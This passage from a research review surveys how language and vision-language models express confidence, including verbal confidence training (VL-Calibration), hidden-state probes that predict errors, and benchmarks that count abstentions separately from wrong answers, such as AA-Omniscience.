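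Outside severe darkness, the advantage of token probability is based on only about 65 errors that Qwen2-VL made across 18 conditions, all on the same hundred photographs from one dataset. The AUROC of 0.92 on undamaged photographs depends on a single wrong answer, so the confidence interval of 0.86 to 0.97 that Ferdous gives is too narrow, because resampling the same data can never produce a different error. Token probability did better in most conditions, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In severe darkness, the one condition with many errors, stated confidence did no worse than token probability.

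Ferdous accepts that the prompt's wording may also partly explain the constant number, because its worked example included the line "Confidence: 85". SmolVLM gave a readable confidence only once in fifteen trial attempts with three different prompts.

### Where the number comes from

A model that always states the same confidence may still contain information about whether its answers are right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes tuned text-only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. The entropy of their token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their stated confidence does. The paper calls this a readout failure, meaning that the signal exists but the stated confidence doesn't reflect it.

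In a larger model, stated confidence does partly reflect an internal assessment of the answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, traced how the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 produced its confidence rating on text questions. The model's answer ended with a line break, followed by a request to rate its confidence. The hidden state at the line break already contained an assessment of the answer, before the model had read the request. When the researchers copied that state from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Preventing the model from looking back at the question and answer when it produced the rating made almost no difference. The model was evidently retrieving a stored assessment instead of making a new one.

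That assessment is more than a summary of token probabilities, which explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Gemma's stated confidence therefore reflects its internal state at least partly, but confidence that reflects a model's internal state can still be a poor guide to error. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 of its average token probability. In another text-only experiment, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) identifies a hidden state that predicts both stated and probability-based confidence but separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

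### Training two numbers instead of one

If a model has a signal of its own uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't convey, training might help. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes overconfidence in text-only forecasting as a failure of self-report more than of self-knowledge, and suggests such training as a next step. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) developed training of this kind for multimodal models in *VL-Calibration*.

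Their model describes what it sees, reasons, answers, and then gives one score from 0 to 10 for the description and another for the reasoning. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, these are $c_{\text{vis}}$ and $c_{\text{reas}}$. The overall confidence is their harmonic mean:

$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

The harmonic mean of a model's stated confidence in its perception and in its reasoning is low if either score is low. For example, a model might give 0.2 for its perception of a bridge and 0.9 for its reasoning. Their harmonic mean is 0.33, while their ordinary average is 0.55.

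The researchers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several responses to each question and training favours those with the highest reward:

$$R = y - 2(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4\,(c_{\text{vis}} - S)^2$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is a Brier penalty on the overall confidence. The third needs a target for visual confidence, and the training data doesn't record whether each description is correct. Xiao and colleagues therefore estimate a target $S$ from

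$$s = \log D - \log H$$

$D$ is how much the description's token probabilities change when random masking hides 80% of the picture, and $H$ is their average entropy. The researchers rescale $s$ to between 0 and 1 by comparing it with other responses in the same training batch. A description gets a high target if it depends on the picture and the model was certain while writing it. When a response is wrong, they also penalise the least certain parts of the description up to 10% more.

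Like VAUQ's image-information score, the target can be high when the model relies on the picture but misreads it. Xiao and colleagues tested the target on 1,500 descriptions, using Gemini 3 Pro to label each one correct or incorrect. The target separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75. This makes it useful, but training on it will sometimes reward high visual confidence in a false description.

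The table gives average results for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on thirteen benchmarks, most of them mathematical.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 0.52 | 0.421 |
| One confidence score, with a Brier penalty (an earlier method, RLCR) | 70.4% | 0.69 | 0.167 |
| Two scores, no visual target | 70.1% | 0.68 | 0.164 |
| Two scores, with the visual target | 71.5% | 0.75 | 0.121 |
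| The same, with the extra penalty on uncertain description | 72.7% | 0.76 | 0.098 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with a single score. Splitting the score in two did not help until the new score had a visual target to match. With the target and the extra penalty, AUROC was 0.07 higher than with the earlier method, a substantial gain for a score that needs no extra runs after training.

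The training also makes the model's stated confidence fall further when the picture is missing. When the researchers removed the images from DynaMath, a set of visual maths problems, average confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22. The drop was smaller before training (0.93 to 0.70) and with RLCR (0.94 to 0.53).

Xiao and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 of the trained model's answers by hand. They sorted the wrong answers that had an overall confidence above 0.4, a rather low threshold for "high confidence", by cause. The most common cause was visual hallucination, in which the model described something that wasn't in the picture or misread what was, even though visual confidence should expose such errors. The other causes were faulty logical shortcuts and expectations that overrode the image. The review has no category for missing knowledge, perhaps because few of the benchmarks depend on obscure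 facts.

### Does the number depend on the reasoning?

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether stated confidence depends on the text before it, which they call the trajectory. They compared Qwen3-VL before and after VL-Calibration training.

The researchers swapped the description, the reasoning or the answer for an alternative and left the rest unchanged. They compared the model's probabilities for the eleven possible confidence scores before and after each swap, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. They counted a divergence of 0.1 or less as almost no change. For example, if the probability of a 9 drops from 90% to 60% and the remaining probability is on 8 in both cases, the divergence is 0.09. The table gives the share of swaps that barely changed the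 confidence of the 4-billion-parameter model, as a range across four sets of maths problems.

| Part replaced | Before calibration training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the picture | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

The rise for descriptions is striking, but it was much smaller in the 8-billion-parameter model, from 64–73% to 70–79%. Stability may also not be a fault here. The researchers instructed the model that wrote the new descriptions to stay consistent with the image and keep the same final answer, and if two descriptions are both accurate, a well-founded confidence should be about the same for both. The comparison is also uneven because the trained model has two scores and the researchers averaged the divergences, so a swap that moves only the visual score counts for half as much. Stable confidence is harder to justify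 when the answer is swapped, although two wrong answers should both get a low score.

Next, the researchers masked a growing share of the description and reasoning when the model stated its confidence, but left the answer visible. Confidence dropped slightly as they masked up to 75% of the text, then rose when they masked all of it. A model that based its confidence on its reasoning should have become less sure, but the rise doesn't show that the number is arbitrary, because the model could still judge the answer from the question and the picture.

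The third test used the model's expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These appeared in 22.5% of responses before training and 57.2% after. Yang and colleagues cut each response just before the expression and again at the end of that sentence, kept the final answer fixed and compared the model's confidence at the two points. It changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases before training and 49.0% after. The trained model thus reacted to hesitation more often, but not in a consistent direction, and the untrained model's confidence didn't consistently drop either. Some rises in confidence are reasonable, since a recheck can confirm an answer, but others clearly aren't. In one example, the untrained model corrected itself repeatedly, ended with a wrong answer and stated a confidence of 9 out of 10.

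### Two scores for trajectory grounding

Yang and colleagues turned these tests into two trajectory-grounding scores. With $\mu$ for the model's expected confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over questions, they are

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mu_{\text{text visible}} - \mu_{\text{text hidden}} \qquad\qquad \text{TGS-pair} = \mu_{\text{sound text}} - \mu_{\text{flawed text}}$$

TGS-self measures whether a model becomes more confident when it sees its own description and reasoning, while TGS-pair measures whether one planted error makes it less confident. For each pair, a larger model that had the right answer wrote a sound description and solution. The researchers then introduced a false visual detail, a mistake in the reasoning that left the final answer unchanged, or a wrong answer. One version in each pair is therefore meant to be worse, which avoids the main problem with the description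 swaps. The researchers scored about 18,300 pairs of each type from ten benchmarks.

| Model | AUROC | ECE | TGS-self | TGS-pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 0.54 | 0.432 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 4B, after | 0.76 | 0.116 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| 8B, before training | 0.56 | 0.402 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B, after | 0.77 | 0.081 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Training greatly improved AUROC and ECE but neither grounding score. TGS-self clearly fell at both sizes, while the fall in TGS-pair at 4B was well within the margin of error. TGS-pair stayed positive on all ten benchmarks, so the trained model responded to planted errors in the right direction, by about 5 or 6 points out of 100.

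Those small responses partly reflect how subtle the errors were. A typical edit to a description or solution changed less than 2% of the words. Another model, asked which version in a pair was flawed, chose correctly only 72 to 76% of the time. A model that doesn't notice an error can't lower its confidence because of it, even if it reads everything it wrote.

### Right on average, wrong in the single case

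Both sets of results can be true. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 easy questions right and 30 of 100 hard ones. It states 0.9 for every easy question and 0.3 for every hard one, regardless of its reasoning. Its ECE is 0, and its AUROC over all 200 answers is 0.81, higher than those of the trained models in the table. A system that answers only when the stated confidence is 0.9 would have an error rate of 10%, which may be good enough. But the confidence is the same for every easy question, so it can't help to find the ten errors among them.

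VL-Calibration probably teaches the model, in part, to give a fixed confidence for each type of question. Its AUROC is high within individual benchmarks, so the model hasn't just learned which benchmark a question comes from, but it could still be telling easy questions from hard ones within a benchmark. The strongest evidence comes from subsets of MM-Vet and GQA, which contain more general questions about pictures. Yang and colleagues found that training changed AUROC on these by no more than about 0.01 at either model size, and ECE got slightly worse at 4B. The model may have learned which maths problems it tends to get wrong, which would be of little use elsewhere. However, its confidence also drops sharply when the picture is missing and shows a small but consistent response to planted errors, and a fixed number for each type of question would produce neither effect.

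A stated confidence of 0.9 is therefore best read as an estimate of how often the model is right on similar questions. Such an estimate can help detect ignorance. If a model has learned that it usually fails on questions about obscure buildings, it could state a low confidence for "St Mary" without checking anything about the church. The estimate does not help when the model misreads one medicine label of a kind it usually reads correctly, because confidence would have to fall in response to the misreading itself. Of the three kinds of planted error, false visual details lowered confidence the least.

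## What hidden states reveal about whether a model knows

A model's stated confidence can leave out information that its hidden states contain, so researchers also read the hidden states directly. A hidden state is the list of numbers, often several thousand of them, that one layer of a model computes for one token. To build a probe, researchers record hidden states for many questions, label each question by whether the model answered it correctly, and fit a small classifier to the labels. The simplest version is

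$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ and $b$ are numbers learned from the labelled examples, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Learning $w$ and $b$ doesn't change the model.

If $s$ separates right answers from wrong ones on new questions, the hidden states contain information that correlates with correctness. The model may still not use that information. For example, when someone asks what year the bridge in a photograph opened, a probe could probably detect from the hidden states whether it was raining, though rain has no bearing on the answer. The information may also reflect something other than knowledge, such as how hard the question is for any model or how strongly this model favours one answer.

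A probe can easily pick up the wrong signal. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found this in *Correctness Is a Direction*, which used text-only models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They averaged differences between hidden states over a small set of questions instead of fitting a classifier. One direction led from a question alone to the same question with the right answer, and the other led from wrong answers to the right one. The first direction was far more consistent across questions. But when they used it to choose among the options in science questions with Gemma 2 2B, only 28% of the choices were right, compared with 44% using token probability and 67% using the second direction. The first direction had mostly captured the presence of an answer, whether right or wrong.

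### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

Some of the clearest evidence that hidden states hold knowledge missing from the output comes from *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of three text-only models. It defines a model's knowledge of a question by pairing each right answer $a$ with each wrong answer $\tilde a$ and counting how often a score $S$ ranks the right one higher:

$$K = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } S(a) > S(\tilde a)}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

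$K$ is calculated like AUROC, but over the candidate answers to a single question. It measures external knowledge when the score $S$ is the model's token probability, and internal knowledge when $S$ comes from a probe on the hidden states. Suppose the candidates for the village church are St Botolph, the right answer, and four wrong saints. If token probability ranks Botolph third, above two of the four wrong saints, external knowledge is 0.5. If the probe ranks him first, internal knowledge is 1.

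Internal knowledge was on average 40% higher in relative terms. In some cases the probe ranked the answers perfectly, even though the model never produced the right one in 1,000 attempts. Such cases weaken any test that infers ignorance from failed attempts, including the six in *HACK*.

However, the probe in this study scores answers someone else has supplied. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and a user who photographs a church has no list of candidate names to offer. The probe learned from other questions, so it can't have learned the church's saint from its training labels. It could still have learned a general rule, for instance that an unusual answer is more often right than an obvious one.

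### Accuracy on familiar questions, consistency elsewhere

Without a supplied answer, a probe has only the question to work from. To study what models learn in that case, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten small, open-weight text models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. The questions covered college subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. The test used whole topics, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, that were left out of training.

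The method involved training small add-on components inside the model, called LoRA adapters, as well as a linear probe. It therefore had more freedom than an ordinary probe, which uses the hidden states unchanged.

They compared the trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Output consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

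$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

$H(p)$ is the entropy of the probabilities over the $M$ options. An invented question with four options shows how the two can come apart.

| Model | Probabilities | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady and right | 0.97 on the right option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Steady and wrong | 0.97 on one wrong option, 0.01 on each of the others | 0.01 | 0.88 |
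| Undecided | 0.25 on each option | 0.25 | 0 |

Before training, the models' stated estimates had a correlation of only 0.04 with their accuracy. After training, the correlation was 0.73 on the held-out topics. But for Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence formed a U when plotted against accuracy, because it was high where the model nearly always chose the right option and also on many questions where it nearly always chose the same wrong one. It never fell below 25%, the chance level, even where accuracy was close to zero.

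Arithmetic gave the opposite result, with confidence correlating more closely with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The held-out arithmetic topic was easy multiplication, and training had included harder multiplication and easy addition and subtraction, so the test questions closely resembled the training questions. To check whether this resemblance was the reason, Yax and colleagues tested every model on every dataset. The table gives the correlation with accuracy minus the correlation with consistency, so a negative number means confidence correlated more closely with consistency.

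| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | College subjects and medicine | −0.14 |
| College subjects or medicine | All five test sets | −0.13 |

The same pattern held for individual questions. The less a test question resembled the 100 nearest training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency, with a correlation of 0.49. The order of learning also fits this pattern, as models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. Outside arithmetic, they tracked accuracy only on the training questions, so they had not learned to recognise their failures on new ones.

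A probe at the end of the network might just be reading the answer probabilities, which the model computes there, so the researchers retrained everything with the probe in the middle. The probe still tracked consistency on college subjects and medicine, with a difference of −0.13. On arithmetic, the advantage of accuracy over consistency fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

The correlations differ modestly outside arithmetic, and a competent model is usually right when it is consistent, so the two signals overlap. Yax and colleagues don't report how well confidence ranks equally consistent answers, a comparison that would show whether confidence carries any information about accuracy beyond consistency.

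### Why consistent errors get through

Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.97 in each of 100 medical questions, and that option is right in 80 of them. If nothing in the hidden states separates the 80 from the 20, the confidence estimate with the smallest squared error is the average accuracy, 0.80, for every question. That estimate can't single out the errors, even though the training used the correct answers. Training on examples of the model's own errors helps when new questions are similar, because the model can learn that it tends to fail on that kind of question.

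Yax and colleagues suggest that training may never solve this, because models learn from text that contains mistakes, and a false belief may produce the same internal signal as a true one. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in text models, arguing that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model has recalled knowledge, and much less whether the answer is true. Errors that draw on a real association produce hidden states that largely overlap with those of correct answers, while other errors form distinct clusters and are easier to detect. Calling Sydney the capital of Australia would probably be an error of the first kind, and inventing a date for an unknown bridge one of the second.

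If that is right, probes should be better at detecting ignorance than at detecting error. The two studies seem to lead to different predictions about the village church. The model has learned nothing about this building, so Cheang and colleagues' result suggests that a probe could flag the guess "St Mary". But the guess is highly consistent, so a probe like those of Yax and colleagues would not flag it.

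Other results suggest that probes measure more than consistency. In Tan and colleagues' tests and in *HACK*, both on text-only models, probes caught more of the errors that models made consistently or with certainty than certainty scores did, though some of that advantage may depend on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60% of the probe signal across 14 models. The rest could not be recovered from the output, so probes add some information beyond token probabilities.

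### Predicting one model's errors from another's hidden states

The information that hidden states add could still reflect the difficulty of the question rather than what the model knows. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes on one text model's hidden states to predict whether another model would answer the same question correctly. If a probe detects what a particular model has learned, it should predict that model's correctness better from the model's own hidden states than from another's.

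On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states were little or no better than another model's at predicting whether it would answer correctly. This is hard to interpret, because any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so signs that one would fail usually applied to the other too. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own hidden states did slightly better for factual questions but not for mathematics. This advantage appeared in the early-to-middle layers and grew with depth, which fits the idea that it comes from recall.

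The advantage is real but very small. The published differences imply that probes on a model's own states had an AUROC of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across all the factual questions, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 on those where the models disagreed. Those questions are hard for a probe by design, because it can't rely on difficulty that both models share. Even so, most of what such probes detect seems to be common to different models. A probe might correctly flag a question about an obscure church as risky without detecting whether this particular model has learned the answer.

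### Predicting errors about images before the answer

*HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) applied probes to eight open multimodal models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters. It used 10,000 questions from six benchmarks, including POPE and HallusionBench, and GPT-4 marked the models' answers. Each probe was a small neural network that predicted, before the model wrote anything, whether the answer would be wrong. The table gives the average AUROC for three kinds of input.

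| Input to the probe | What it can reflect | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Average output of the image encoder | The picture | 0.69 |
| Final-layer hidden state at the last image token | The picture, as processed by the language model | 0.69 |
| Final-layer hidden state at the last question token | The picture and the question | 0.87 |

With the third input, seven of the eight models scored between 0.90 and 0.93. The exception was FastVLM, at 0.61.

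These high scores probably depend heavily on recognising kinds of question. For Qwen2.5-VL, the image encoder's output alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79. The encoder processes the picture without the question, so its output can't show whether the model knows the answer. It probably predicts errors because some kinds of picture tend to come with hard questions. The hidden state at the last question token may also partly reflect the kind of question. For Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 and Phi-4, its AUROC was already 0.86 at the first layer tested, before most of the processing that recall would need, compared with a peak of 0.92 to 0.93.

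The researchers split the questions at random, so every benchmark appeared in both the training and test data. The error rate was 47% on questions about video and the order of events but 7% on questions about attributes such as colour, so a probe could do well just by recognising the question type. Scores within a single type are more informative. They averaged 0.86 for attributes and 0.69 for knowledge and identity, which covers landmarks, celebrities and artworks and is the type closest to the bridge example. The score for video and the order of events was 0.46, but this came from only about 34 test questions.

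Kogilathota and colleagues did not compare the probes with token probabilities or test them on a benchmark left out of training. They estimated how well the probes would work as a filter. At the best threshold for each model, the third kind of probe caught 57 to 80% of errors in the seven models where it worked well, but the models would have answered about half of the flagged questions correctly.

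### Missing evidence in videos

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) tested whether probes for a different property, whether the model has the evidence needed to answer a question, carry over to new material. Their benchmark has 1,404 pairs of simulated physics tasks, each with one task that can be answered and one that the model should decline. In the second task, a wall hides the outcome, the video stops before the outcome is settled, or the question itself has no answer, for instance because it asks about a ball of a colour that isn't there.

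The benchmark's score combines both abilities:

$$\text{PECS} = \text{Acc} \times \max(0,\; R - F)$$

Acc is accuracy on the answerable tasks, $R$ is the share of unanswerable tasks that the model declines, and $F$ is the share of answerable tasks that it declines. A model that always answers or always declines scores 0.

The best of 16 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.29. It answered 63% of the answerable tasks correctly and declined 49% of the unanswerable ones. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort declined only 10%. The prompt may have contributed, since it described the model as part of a robot and required a final answer. When the researchers added an instruction to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient, Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 83% of the unanswerable tasks, up from 30%.

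The hidden states of Qwen3-VL 8B did distinguish answerable from unanswerable tasks. The researchers divided the tasks into four sets, trained a probe on one set and tested it on another. Across the twelve combinations, AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.91. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.88 when they kept only the unanswerable tasks that the model had answered anyway and their answerable partners. The hidden states therefore often contained information about missing evidence that the model's answer didn't reflect. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the test data to choose the best of 37 layers for each combination. Probes on Gemma 4 and a LLaVA video model also transferred between sets, again with large differences between combinations.

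A probe alone can't show that this information affects behaviour, so Pramono and colleagues also used steering, as in *HACK*. They took the average difference in hidden states between unanswerable and answerable tasks, and added it to the model's hidden states while it worked on answerable tasks from another set. When the prompt allowed "I don't know", Qwen3-VL declined 54% of these tasks, up from 11%. With the ordinary prompt, the share rose from 0% to 1%. Steering directions from the sets with hidden outcomes or unobservable details raised the share to 75%, while equally strong directions from the videos that stopped early raised it only to 15%. This suggests that disturbing the hidden states is not enough to make the model decline.

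This is good evidence that a model can hold information about uncertainty without expressing it, but the uncertainty here is more like the blurred medicine label than the village church. The benchmark's labels record whether the evidence was present, and the benchmark doesn't test whether the model has learned a fact. Khang Vo and colleagues tested both, and their probes also detected damaged pictures far better than they separated facts the model didn't know from facts it knew but couldn't recall.

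### Transfer to new kinds of question

A probe that measured knowledge in general should work on subjects outside its training data. Armstrong and colleagues found that a probe's success on new questions depends on how different they are from the training questions. A direction computed from science questions also beat token probability on related school subjects, by 6 to 20 percentage points, but it failed on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for science questions, school biology and TruthfulQA were almost at right angles, so a score along one gave very little information about scores along the others. They conclude that these models represent several separate kinds of correctness. Their paper also appears under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may have become more doubtful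 about how much hidden states add.

In *A Systematic Assessment of Weak-to-Strong Confidence Prediction in Large Language Models*, Zhu et al. (2026) similarly found that probes that use a weaker text model to predict a stronger one's confidence transferred poorly to other datasets. They recommend these probes only for questions like those in the training data. The probes in *TRAPSBench* transferred better, but all four of its sets came from the same simulator.

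Two findings still suggest that probes detect some knowledge. On factual questions where two models disagree, a model's own hidden states work better than the other model's, which shared difficulty can't explain. A probe can also rank first an answer that the model never gives, which the concentration of the model's answers can't explain. But the first effect is tiny, and the second requires a list of candidate answers. For a user who has only the question and the model's reply, a probe, like stated confidence, mainly estimates how often the model is right on similar questions. If the questions change, the probe's developer would have to label new answers and retrain it.

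## Declining to answer, and counting wrong answers apart from admitted ignorance

Using a probe requires access to a model's hidden states, but any user can see when a model answers "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. If models abstained exactly when they lacked the knowledge, users could recognize ignorance without a separate uncertainty score.

A model can have at least three good reasons to decline to answer. The image may lack the evidence, as when a user asks how strong some tablets are and the label is blurred. The question may have no single answer, as when a photograph shows two bridges and the user asks what year "the bridge" opened. Or the model may not know the fact, as when a user asks which saint an obscure village church is named after. Blurred labels and ambiguous questions are unanswerable for every model, so researchers can mark them once and test any model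 on them. Some models may have learned the church's saint while others haven't, which is probably why most multimodal tests leave out questions of this third kind.

### Questions that no model should answer

Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certainly Uncertain*, compared their own dataset with seven earlier benchmarks of hallucination or refusal, none of which covered missing knowledge. Their dataset, CertainlyUncertain, has about 178,000 questions about images in five categories:

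- **Knowledge:** the answer requires information from outside the image.
- **Complexity:** the question is too complicated for an exact answer.
- **Extraneous:** something the question asks about is missing from the image.
- **Temporal:** the question concerns a past or future event that the image can't settle.
- **Ambiguity:** the question has several possible readings.

They class temporal and ambiguous questions as aleatoric and the rest as epistemic, including questions about objects that aren't in the picture, even though no training could make those questions answerable.

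Nearly every unanswerable question has an answerable partner. For the extraneous category, the researchers used software to mask an object in a photograph and fill the gap with plausible background. GPT-4V then wrote a question that could be answered from the original picture but not from the altered one. The researchers made more pairs by taking existing questions and altering their pictures. For the other categories, GPT-4 read a detailed human description of a photograph and wrote one answerable and one unanswerable question about it. One of the researchers checked about 6,000 extraneous test questions by hand and threw out 1,200, so a similar share of the unchecked training questions may be faulty.

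The knowledge category comes closest to testing for ignorance, but its questions are labeled unanswerable regardless of what the tested model knows. If "What year did this bridge open?" were one of them, a model that had learned the year and answered correctly would be marked wrong.

Chandu and colleagues also propose a metric, confidence-weighted accuracy. With $a$ for the grade of an answer (0, 0.5 or 1) and $P$ for the model's own estimate that the answer is right, obtained much like P(true), each answer scores

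$$s = \begin{cases} a\,P & \text{if } a > 0 \\ -P & \text{if } a = 0 \end{cases}$$

The metric adds the model's confidence to its score when an answer is right and subtracts it when the answer is wrong. An "I don't know" counts as right if the question is unanswerable. This penalises confident errors, but it also rewards exaggerated confidence. Suppose a model is right on 60% of its answers. If it gives each a confidence of 0.6, its average score is $0.6 \times 0.6 - 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. If it gives each a confidence of 1, the average rises to 0.20. The Brier score would favour a confidence of 0.6, which matches the model's accuracy.

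On this benchmark, GPT-4V was right on 72% of a small sample. LLaVA-1.5 7B was right on 47% of the test questions, but its confidence-weighted accuracy was close to zero because it was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. Training on the new dataset raised the accuracy of Qwen-VL-Chat from 64% to 79% and its confidence-weighted accuracy from 13% to 49%. The benefit partly carried over to UNK-VQA, another set of answerable and unanswerable questions, where accuracy rose from 41% to 61%. Accuracy on ordinary VQAv2 questions fell from 73% to 70%, but mixing in general training data eliminated this loss.

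Newer models still rarely decline unless someone prompts them to. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) built a benchmark of 2,079 questions from MMMU and a set of questions about long documents. They made about half unanswerable, for instance by masking part of a diagram, removing a page or adding a contradictory caption. The table gives results on the 553 MMMU questions. Each cell shows the share of unanswerable questions the system declined, then the share of answerable ones it declined, which can be worked out from the published rates.

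| Set-up | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 1%, 0% | 5%, 1% | 4%, 1% |
| Prompt that warns of penalties for errors | 42%, 5% | 37%, 11% | 18%, 2% |
| Second agent checks each answer | 83%, 50% | 62%, 22% | 56%, 29% |

The warning made all three models decline far more of the unanswerable questions than of the answerable ones. They evidently had some information about which questions lacked an answer but didn't use it under the ordinary prompt. The instruction to say "I don't know" had a similar effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro in *TRAPSBench*. The checking agent caught more unanswerable questions, but with Claude it also declined half of the answerable ones, and the share of answerable questions that the system got right fell from 61% to 38%.

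Madhusudhan and colleagues conclude that models decline when a gap is obvious but try to work around evidence that is damaged or inconsistent. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude declined 79% of the MMMU questions that the researchers had rewritten to ask for something unavailable, but only 26% of those where they had masked or cropped the picture. On the document questions, it declined 86% when the evidence was missing and 38% when the document contradicted itself.

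### News from after the training

One way to test for missing facts is to ask a model about events that happened after its training. In 2024, Chen and colleagues collected news stories and pictures from that July and had GPT-3.5 turn them into 20,968 multiple-choice questions. They put 1,000 of these to GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, both released earlier that year. GPT-4o declined to answer 6.1% of the questions and Claude 13.3%. When the prompt told the models to say so if they didn't know, the figures rose to 69.7% and 67.7%.

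These models are long out of date, but the design is still useful because it guarantees that the events are new to the model. Some questions may still be answerable from the picture or general knowledge. The design also has no questions that the model should answer, so a model that always declined would get a perfect score.

The same study provides a check on that. The researchers asked LLaVA-1.5 7B each question in four other datasets ten times and counted a question as known only if all ten answers were right. Without a prompt to admit ignorance, the model never declined to answer. The table shows how often it declined with such a prompt.

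| Dataset | Unknown questions declined | Known questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general) | 27% | 7% |
| SEED-Bench (general) | 21% | 10% |
| MobileVQA | 64% | 23% |
| PathVQA (pathology) | 59% | 48% |

On MMBench, declining was a reasonable sign of ignorance. On PathVQA, the model declined 95 of the 198 questions it could answer, and it declined only a slightly larger share of the questions it couldn't.

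*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (2024), a study of text-only models, defines abstention precision as the share of declined questions that the model would have got wrong, and abstention recall as the share of would-be errors that it declined. If unknown questions are counted as would-be errors, LLaVA's abstention precision on PathVQA was 94%. However, 93% of the questions were unknown, so declining at random would have given almost the same precision.

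### Counting right, wrong and declined

Ordinary accuracy treats "I don't know" and a wrong answer alike. Counting them separately shows what a model does when it can't give the right answer. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions about photographs of buildings:

| | Guesser | Decliner |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Declined | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-right answers that were asserted | 100% | 25% |
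| Right minus wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Accuracy when it answers | 60% | 86% |

A user who can't check the answers is much better off with the decliner, although both models have the same accuracy.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scores text-only questions this way. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software. Models have no search tools, and the prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident. With $c$ for right answers, $p$ for partly right ones, $i$ for wrong ones and $a$ for abstentions, the two main scores are

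$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a} \qquad\qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had 39% accuracy, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. The formulas give them net scores of about 0 and −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 26%, so its net score was about −6, higher than GPT-5's.

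Accuracy has since risen a great deal. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 57% of those it didn't get right. Even the leading model therefore gives a wrong answer more often than not when it doesn't have the right one. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

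The hallucination rate needs to be read alongside accuracy because it doesn't measure how much a model knows. In an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declined nearly everything it couldn't answer. The net score can also rank a model highly for declining to answer. A model that declined every question would score 0, which Jackson and colleagues note would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch.

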